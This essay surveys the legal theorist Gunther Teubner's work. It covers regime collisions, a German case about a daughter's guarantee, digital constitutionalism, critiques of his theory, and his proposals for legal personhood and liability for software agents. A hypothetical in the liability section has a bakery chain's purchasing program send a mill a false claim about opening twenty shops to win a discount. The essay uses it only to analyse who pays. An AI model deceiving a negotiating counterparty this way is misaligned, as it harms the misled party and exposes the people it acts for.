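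Teubner's solution comes from private international law, the rules by which national courts deal with foreign law. A German court may have to apply French law to a contract, and it normally does so, but it refuses if the result would violate basic principles of German law. German and French courts manage this without a higher court above them both. Teubner wants the tribunals of transnational regimes similarly to take each other's norms into account when they decide cases. He points out that the WTO's tribunals already do this in disputes about trade and health or trade and the environment. He also wants each tribunal to measure its rules against some idea of the common good of world society, although he admits that any such idea is a fiction that each regime constructs from its own point of view.

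This still leaves trade lawyers to decide how much health matters in a trade dispute. Teubner's position on Europe suggests he sees this problem. He rejects a general hierarchy between national constitutional courts and the European courts in Luxembourg and Strasbourg, but he would give the European courts the final say where a quasi-federal order depends on it. No court could do this for world trade and world health.

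### A daughter's guarantee

Teubner found the same kind of collision in an ordinary German contract. According to the facts set out by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, a 21-year-old woman signed a guarantee at her father's savings bank on 29 November 1982. She had been unemployed for a long time and had just started work in a fish factory. She earned about DM 1,150 a month after tax and owned nothing. Her father, an estate agent who also developed flats, wanted to raise his credit limit from DM 50,000 to DM 100,000, and the bank had asked for his daughter as guarantor. A bank employee told her that she was not taking on any important obligation and that he needed the paper for his files.

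In fact the form covered everything her father owed the bank, up to DM 100,000 plus interest. Nobody told her that he already owed about DM 2.5 million on a building loan. He later gave up the agency to become a shipowner and got into difficulties, and the bank demanded the DM 100,000 from his daughter. Even without the interest, this was more than seven years of her entire pay.

The bank won before the Bundesgerichtshof in 1989, but the Federal Constitutional Court overturned that judgment (Bundesverfassungsgericht 1993). It held that civil courts must review a contract that places an unusually heavy burden on one side and results from structurally unequal bargaining. The case went back to the Bundesgerichtshof, which declared the guarantee void because it offended good morals. Teubner had written his doctoral thesis on the good morals clause.

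In an essay of 2000, Teubner argued that the case was about the family. Lawyers usually read it as a case about unequal bargaining power, in which the contract fails because an inexperienced young woman could not really negotiate with a bank. Teubner thought this reading too harmless. A daughter helps her father because he is her father, whereas a bank lends after calculating its risk. Here the bank used her loyalty as security for a business loan, which Teubner saw as an intrusion of economic rationality into family solidarity. The constitution protects the family, and in his view civil courts should enforce that protection against a bank as well as against the state.

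If the daughter had been an experienced accountant who understood the form but could not bring herself to refuse her father, the argument from unequal bargaining would have helped her little, but Teubner's would still apply. The second judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof has elements of both arguments. The judges relied partly on a provision that parents and children owe each other assistance and consideration. They found that the father had violated it by asking for the signature, and held the bank responsible for ignoring this. But they were still mainly concerned with whether she had decided freely.

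Teubner calls the Constitutional Court's case-by-case correction of unequal contracts paternalistic, but his own approach could easily become more so. Some adults who understand the risk still want to stake their income on a parent's business, and a court that protected the family as an institution might have to stop them.

### Private rules for the digital world

In 2004 Teubner began writing about a constitution for the internet, and in 2023 he and Angelo Golia edited *Digital Constitution*, a 361-page symposium in the *Indiana Journal of Global Legal Studies*. He finds it striking that private law supplies nearly all the rules of online life. People accept a company's terms when they open an account, and those terms largely determine what they may say and what happens if they break a rule.

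Teubner wants companies, legislatures and civil courts to share the constitutional work. If a social network deletes a user's post, the company should have its own procedure for hearing the complaint. The legislature can set minimum standards for such procedures, and a civil court can examine whether the company's terms are acceptable. A company's appeals body knows the platform best but is the least independent of the three, so much depends on the legislature and the courts.

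Nofar Sheffi, writing in the 2024 special issue on Teubner's work, pointed out that before any terms of use apply, the engineers who design the internet's protocols decide how far a government or a company can control the traffic. These apparently technical choices have often followed political ideas, such as the Californian counterculture's liking for decentralisation. Teubner agreed that scholars preoccupied with the economic power of the big platforms tend to overlook this. He asked whether reforms could turn ICANN into a deliberating body of the kind Sciulli had in mind. He also counts liability for algorithms as part of the digital constitution.

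### Rights against more than the state

Langford (2025), in *Between social science and cognitive science*, uses Luhmann's 1965 book on fundamental rights to show how far Teubner moved from Luhmann. Luhmann thought these rights kept politics from taking over the rest of society, and he discussed them within a national constitution. Teubner applies the idea worldwide, to every function system that expands at the expense of others. He is especially concerned with harm to body and mind that no identifiable person causes. According to Langford, this concern grew out of Teubner's earlier work on how law creates legal persons, from which he had learned that law itself is expansive.

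Atina Krajewska, another contributor to the special issue, described how medicine, religion and politics compete to set the norms for a woman's decision about abortion. Teubner agreed and added that law intrudes on the decision too. He suggested that the law might prohibit itself from intervening in abortion at all. That would end criminal prohibitions, but if a hospital turned a woman away, she might have no recourse in court.

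Guibentif finds that Teubner says too little about people in *Constitutional Fragments*, given that his theory defends their bodies and minds. The book opens with scandals in which human beings suffer and closes with the dangers that social systems pose to them, but Teubner never treats individuals systematically, and the English edition's index has no entry for them. Teubner proposes that social energy arises when consciousness and communication disturb each other. Guibentif asks how this could work, since people's attention wanders. He thinks that institutions that hold their attention, from workshops to habits of reading and writing, must play a part, and that sociologists need better concepts for what goes on in a mind.

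### "Capitalism with a Human Face"

Vagias Karavas made a more political objection in the special issue, calling Teubner's life project "Capitalism with a Human Face". In 2020 Teubner had generalised Karl Marx's idea of surplus value, arguing that other systems produce drives for more power, reputation or faith comparable to the economic drive for profit. Karavas saw this as a continuation of liberal doctrine, with Adam Smith as its real authority. In his view, the idea that society somehow benefits if every field pursues its own surplus extends Smith's invisible hand beyond the economy.

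Teubner replied that Karavas had concentrated on a single paragraph. In his view these drives do work like an invisible hand, but one that can push towards good or evil. China's new capitalism has reduced hunger but has also brought corruption, exploitation and human rights violations. He asked what abolishing private property would achieve if the drives for power and reputation remained. For his life project, he proposed "Polycontexturality with an ecological face". Polycontexturality is his term for a society with many logics and no single point of view from which to rank them.

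This refutes the charge that he expects the common good to come about by itself. It does less to explain why the economy so often causes the harm in his own examples, such as a bank exploiting a family or drug companies distorting science. He himself writes of "today's overwhelming economization". If all the drives are comparable, he needs to explain why profit is currently the strongest, and Karavas could fairly say that Marx at least offered an explanation.

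Karavas had stressed the psychology of wanting more, while Teubner had concentrated on institutions. Teubner conceded that individuals' desires may drive social systems at least as much as the systems shape those desires. This partly meets the request Guibentif had made nine years earlier.

### Retirement and honours

Teubner gave up the Frankfurt chair in 2009, the year he turned 65. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Literatur über Gunther Teubner* lists a 933-page Festschrift, a volume of essays in his honour. The Frankfurt law faculty issued his 2016 essay as a research paper and listed him there as professor emeritus.

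He went on teaching for several years. In 2009–10 he was a visiting professor in The Hague and Maastricht, and from 2010 to 2013 he was Jean Monnet Professor at the International University College in Turin. He also made shorter visits to Beijing and Shanghai in 2012 and to Copenhagen in 2014 and 2015. Much of his constitutional theory dates from after his retirement, including *Constitutional Fragments*, the article on surplus values and the work with Golia.

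Teubner received his first major German award in 1998 from the association for legal sociology. His Petrazycki prize of 1981 had also come from sociologists. He gave the Storrs Lectures at Yale Law School in 2004. The Accademia dei Lincei elected him a foreign member in 2011, and the British Academy made him a corresponding member in 2013. He had joined Academia Europaea much earlier, in 1988 according to his CV or 1989 according to the academy.

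The CV from Goethe University Frankfurt also lists seven honorary doctorates, none of them from a German university. He received three in 2008, from Lucerne, Tbilisi State University and the Second University of Naples. The others came from Macerata in 2009, Lund in 2010, a public-law institute in Brasília in 2016 and Ilia State University in Georgia in 2017. The Lund degree was a doctorate of philosophy from the faculty of social sciences.

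## From corporate persons to software agents, 1988–2026

Teubner's 2024 essay mentions software agents briefly, in a reply to his colleague Malte Gruber, and does not treat them as a stage of his career, although by then he had been publishing on them for eighteen years. His earlier works suggest that he came to software through company law, where he had already asked what acts when a company acts. *Rights of Non-humans?* (Teubner 2007), a lecture on electronic agents and animals, relied on his 1988 and 1993 papers about companies and corporate groups. The publication list from Goethe University Frankfurt also includes a 2015 Italian collection that covers "collective actors and non-human entities" in one volume.

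### Companies, groups and networks

In a 1988 article on the "essence" of the legal person, Teubner followed Luhmann and argued that a company, as an actor, consists of messages. For the company to exist as an actor, the messages must describe it as a unit, and people must treat certain messages as that unit's own acts. When a purchasing manager signs an order, for example, both sides record it as the company's order, and it remains so after the manager has left. It is still the same company even if every shareholder and employee is replaced over the years. Many American scholars of law and economics instead saw a company as a bundle of contracts between shareholders, managers, employees and lenders. For them, only those people really acted, and saying that a company owned a building or sued its tenants was just shorthand.

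Teubner then took up corporate groups. A parent company may run dozens of subsidiaries, each a separate legal person, so the creditors of a failed subsidiary normally cannot reach the parent's money. In 1990 he described such groups as networks with several centres of decision, or "many-headed hydras", and proposed a drastic extension of liability within them. The kindest comment he remembers from company lawyers was "free-floating construction", by which they meant that it was unlawful. His attempts to find a legal basis for a firm's responsibility to the public met with icy silence in Germany. American colleagues answered, echoing Milton Friedman, that the sole responsibility of business was to make a profit. Teubner attributes these reactions to the period, when most company lawyers wanted to trust the capital markets. They also had a practical reason to resist extending liability, since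 investors often set up subsidiaries to limit what they can lose.

His book on contractual networks (German 2004, English 2011) deals with franchising, just-in-time supply and "virtual" enterprises, in which independent firms work together without a common owner. Each franchised restaurant is a separate business, but customers see one brand, so a hygiene scandal in one restaurant hurts them all. Ordinary contract law treats each pair of parties separately, and company law does not fit because the members keep their own profits. Teubner wanted courts to treat the contracts as connected, so that members would have obligations to the network as well as to their immediate partners. In 2021 he applied this idea to people who work with software.

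### From the rats of Autun to electronic agents

Teubner gave a lecture at the European University Institute on 17 January 2007, based on an article from the previous year. He described how the church court at Autun, in Burgundy, tried the local rats in 1522 for destroying the barley crop. The rats won by default because their lawyer raised so many points of procedure that the judges could not decide when the rats had to appear. In his view, the range of beings that people accept as actors varies with how they organise their society, and does not simply shrink as science advances.

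Teubner wanted to know why anyone personifies a non-human, and found the main reason in uncertainty. Somebody playing chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, cannot work out the next move from the machine's circuits, but can treat it as an opponent, make a move, watch the reply and draw conclusions. This takes up to three assumptions. The player regards the machine as a black box, whose inside does not matter, and supposes that each side's choices depend on the other's, which sociologists call double contingency. Often people also assume that the machine understands them. The player is still uncertain, but can now act. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar proposal, that we predict some systems best by assuming that they have beliefs and aims and act rationally. Teubner's version is about how to deal with the other side, whether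 or not it is rational.

Luhmann recognized only human beings and social systems, such as companies, as actors. He thought that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning. Teubner saw no compelling reason to limit actors to these two kinds, and contract law gave him some evidence. German lawyers had argued for decades about how a passenger can make a contract with a tram's ticket machine when there is no meeting of minds. They found several ways to make the passenger pay the fare, including treating it as compensation for the free ride rather than as payment under a contract. An American model statute expressly allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms.

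Teubner borrowed two concepts from the French sociologist Bruno Latour for a theory that covered such cases. An "actant" is a thing that affects others and resists their plans, even if it understands nothing. A "hybrid" is an association of people and actants in which the people supply the ability to speak and negotiate. Teubner narrowed the concept of an actant because he thought interaction would succeed only with adaptable software and domesticated animals, and not, for example, with trees.

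Teubner disagreed with Latour about who admits new actors. Latour imagined a single collective in which all the professions would debate and decide on candidates. Teubner thought that politics, law, the economy and science each have their own test. In the early twentieth century, trade unions were powerful in politics but had no legal personality, while the companies they bargained with did. A trading program might likewise become an actor in a market without ever becoming one in politics or religion.

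Near the end of the lecture he said that rights for animals protect them against human society, whereas legal status for electronic agents creates "aggressive new action centers" from which society needs protection. His later work on liability takes this contrast further.

### Three risks, and a status for each

Eleven years later Teubner turned this into a proposal for private law. *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), an article in a leading German private-law journal, asked who should pay when software causes a loss. His English summary, *Digital Personhood?*, distinguished three risks. The autonomy risk comes from a program that makes its own decisions. The association risk arises when people and programs work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The network risk arises when many programs interact and nobody can trace what happened.

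For the autonomy risk, he proposed giving programs limited legal personality, meaning legal capacity for certain purposes only. A program could conclude a contract in a company's name, much as an employee does, without becoming a party to it. For the association risk, the human-machine association would itself be the contracting party. For the network risk, the law would define a "risk pool" and make the pool liable, regardless of where in it the harm began.

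Teubner (2019) set three conditions for a program to act autonomously in the legal sense in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, a blog post with the same title as the article. The program must choose between alternatives, it must do so by weighing several criteria against each other, and its programmer must be able to correct the choice but not predict it or explain it afterwards. Intelligence, feelings and self-awareness are irrelevant. The third condition has the odd consequence that a program would lose its legal capacity once engineers could explain its decisions.

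Most German private lawyers think none of this is necessary. They treat a program's declaration as that of the person who uses it. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction, because the user has left the decision about what to declare to the program. The fiction also leaves a gap in liability when a contract goes wrong. Under section 278 of the German Civil Code, a company answers for its employees' faults as if they were its own. But if a program makes the mistake and nobody at the company was careless, the customer bears the loss.

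Many lawyers would close such gaps with strict liability, under which the keeper of a dangerous thing, such as a car, pays for the damage it causes even without being at fault. Teubner thinks this is the wrong model. Strict liability deals with things that are dangerous but lawful to use, so the court does not ask whether anyone acted wrongly, and purely financial losses are usually not covered. He thinks that when a program makes a decision, the court has to ask whether the decision was wrongful.

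### One contract under three liability rules

Teubner worked out the rules with Anna Beckers, a professor of private law at Maastricht with whom he had edited a symposium on societal constitutionalism in 2013. Their book *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2021. The heavily revised German edition, *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme* (2024), also covers ChatGPT.

In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) start their analysis of liability from what people have come to expect of a program in a particular setting. The same program can be an assistant in one firm and part of a team in another, so its technical design alone cannot settle who is liable. They reject both a single rule for all software and separate rules for lawnmowers, surgical robots and kitchen appliances. They think such separate rules would depend on which industry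 lobbied best.

Suppose a bakery chain uses a program to buy flour. To get a discount, the program sends a small mill a false message that the chain is about to open twenty new shops. Nobody at the chain asked for the message or could have foreseen it, and the software company was not careless either. The mill agrees to a year of deliveries at a price that makes sense only for much larger quantities, and loses a lot of money.

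If the program negotiated alone, it is an actant, and Beckers and Teubner apply principal-agent liability. The program's limited personality lets a court treat it as the chain's representative in making the contract and as its helper in any breach of duty. The chain must therefore compensate the mill, just as if a purchasing clerk had written the message. Beckers and Teubner's own example is a Hong Kong investor's $23 million lawsuit against a broker after a trading computer made heavy losses. They call it the first known claim over investment losses caused by an autonomous algorithm.

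Now suppose that the chain's buyer and the program prepared the offer together over several weeks. The program drafted it, the buyer edited the draft, and the program changed its growth forecast in response. Nobody can tell which of them introduced the figure of twenty shops. This is a hybrid, and the rule is network liability. In *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, Beckers and Teubner argue that models of individual accountability fail in such cases. The mill would have to show only that the association as a whole had misled it. According to García-Micó (2023), who reviewed *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, the court would then impose liability on the business in the network that has control and benefits most, usually the manufacturer. The German edition adds that the members would share the cost among themselves afterwards. Here a court might well hesitate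 between the software company and the bakery chain, since the chain got the cheap flour.

Beckers and Teubner offer network liability as a solution under present law. For the future, they propose in the German edition that hybrids become full legal subjects, more than they would grant a program on its own.

In the third version, nobody sends a false message and every program works as its designers intended. The purchasing programs of many bakery chains react to one another's bids and push the price of flour far below cost within an hour. At the lowest point, the mill's sales program accepts a contract for a year. Beckers and Teubner call such interacting programs a crowd, or in German a swarm, and want a fund to pay for the loss. The industry would contribute in advance and again after a loss, as polluters do to the American Superfund for contaminated sites. They would prefer a worldwide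 agreement, but regard a European fund as more realistic and hope other countries would copy it.

Their real case is the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market. The authorities pursued one trader for placing fake orders, although similarly programmed algorithms that reinforced each other seem to have caused most of the damage. Unlike the other two rules, the fund would require somebody to decide whether algorithms had caused a fall in the price of flour or it was an ordinary fall, since prices fall every day and sellers normally bear the loss.

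### The Verfassungsblog debate

In autumn 2019 the *Verfassungsblog*, a German website on constitutional law, published a debate about the 2018 article. Teubner's post on autonomy opened the debate, so in it he anticipates the objections rather than responding to them.

The legal theorist Marietta Auer replied on the same day in *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), calling his proposal a "refreshing anachronism". She argued that even if programs take part in communication, this implies nothing about their legal status, since otherwise ecosystems would have to be legal persons too. If legal capacity were to be extended, she would rather give it to forests, ponds and mudflats. She also objected to his use of "autonomy", noting that engineers and drivers deal with unpredictable events all the time. In private law, autonomy means the capacity to shape one's own life by legal means, such as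 making a contract, and in her view only human beings have it.

Misselhorn (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte, Handlungsfähigkeit und Verantwortung aus philosophischer Sicht*, called the article pioneering and examined its philosophical assumptions about the capacity to act and about responsibility. The two are easily confused. One may say that a chess computer acts, because it selects a move, and still not think it deserves blame for a bad one. People usually blame only those who could have understood why they should act differently. A program does not gain that understanding merely because others address it as an actor.

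Teubner already argues in his opening post that a program becomes an actor through the social dealings in which it takes part, especially business transactions, when people treat what it produces as its contributions, and not through its inner properties. He compares programs to companies, which have no minds either. The comparison works well against anyone who thinks that lawyers can attribute acts only to beings with a mind. It is less convincing about blame, because a company employs people who can understand a reproach and change what the company does. But Teubner's rules do not depend on blaming the program, since under all of them somebody else pays. They determine who compensates the mill and leave open whether anyone or anything deserves reproach for the message.

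The sociologist Alfons Bora sided with Teubner. Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, suggested dropping the will and asking instead whether a program can serve as an address in communication. He looked at words such as "I" and "you", whose reference changes with the speaker. If a program can take a turn in a conversation so that "I" refers to the program, people can attribute the message to it. But he doubted that Teubner should still speak of "action" in large computer networks, where there may be no actor left. He thought that lawyers dealing with such networks simply construct a point at which to stop searching for somebody responsible.

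Auer's most practical objection was about incentives. An employee is careful because he may have to pay if he exceeds his authority. Liability has no such effect on a program, and its makers could simply program it to stay within its authority. She is right about the program, but Teubner's rule is aimed at the company behind it, and a bakery chain that has to pay for false messages has every reason to buy better software. Auer also denied that an uncompensated loss is a scandal, because the law leaves most accidental losses with the people who suffer them. Here Teubner has the better argument, at least for contracts. The mill would get its money back if a clerk had written the message, and it has no way of knowing whether it is dealing with a clerk or a program.

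That still does not show that the program needs legal personality. Teubner says that a helper under section 278 must have legal capacity, and so derives the program's status from the liability. But a court could apply the section to machines by analogy without ruling on their status. Wendehorst (2020), in *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, thinks that the better arguments favour such an analogy for highly autonomous machines. The analogy would give the mill the same compensation as Teubner's first rule.

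### Personality for software since 2024

In 2024 Teubner wrote that it would be premature to make algorithms full legal persons. Full personality would suit programs that did business for themselves, but he saw no established practice of that kind. He did see digital assistance, in which a program acts for somebody else, and he thought this already justified limited personality. Full personality might become necessary later, once people treat algorithms as members of society and attribute responsibilities to them.

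*Bridging the Accountability Gap* (Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle, 2010) proposed a similar timetable after surveying literature that included his Florence lecture. Courts would first stretch existing law, legislators would add limited personhood with strict liability in the medium term, and full personhood would come only in the long term. Teubner makes the last step depend on social practice, which lawyers themselves influence. If courts treat purchasing programs as representatives for twenty years, businesspeople will probably come to see them as actors, and lawyers could then cite this as a reason for going further.

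On 26 June 2026 Teubner was due to speak in Cologne at an event on "The Future of Social Agency and Legal Personhood". The other scheduled speakers were Mireille Hildebrandt, who had co-written the 2010 survey, the sociologist Elena Esposito and the lawyer Horatia Muir Watt. In its announcement (2026), the University of Cologne asked whether giving rights to non-human entities would be a moral transgression, or whether wider legal personhood was necessary to protect humanity from unpredictable algorithms.

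The European Union has not adopted his scheme. The European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots in 2017, but in 2020 it saw no need for one. The Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not at fault. The directive would not help the mill, because it compensates only natural persons and does not cover purely financial loss. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. Whether the mill gets any money therefore depends on national law, and in Germany largely on how the courts read section 278.
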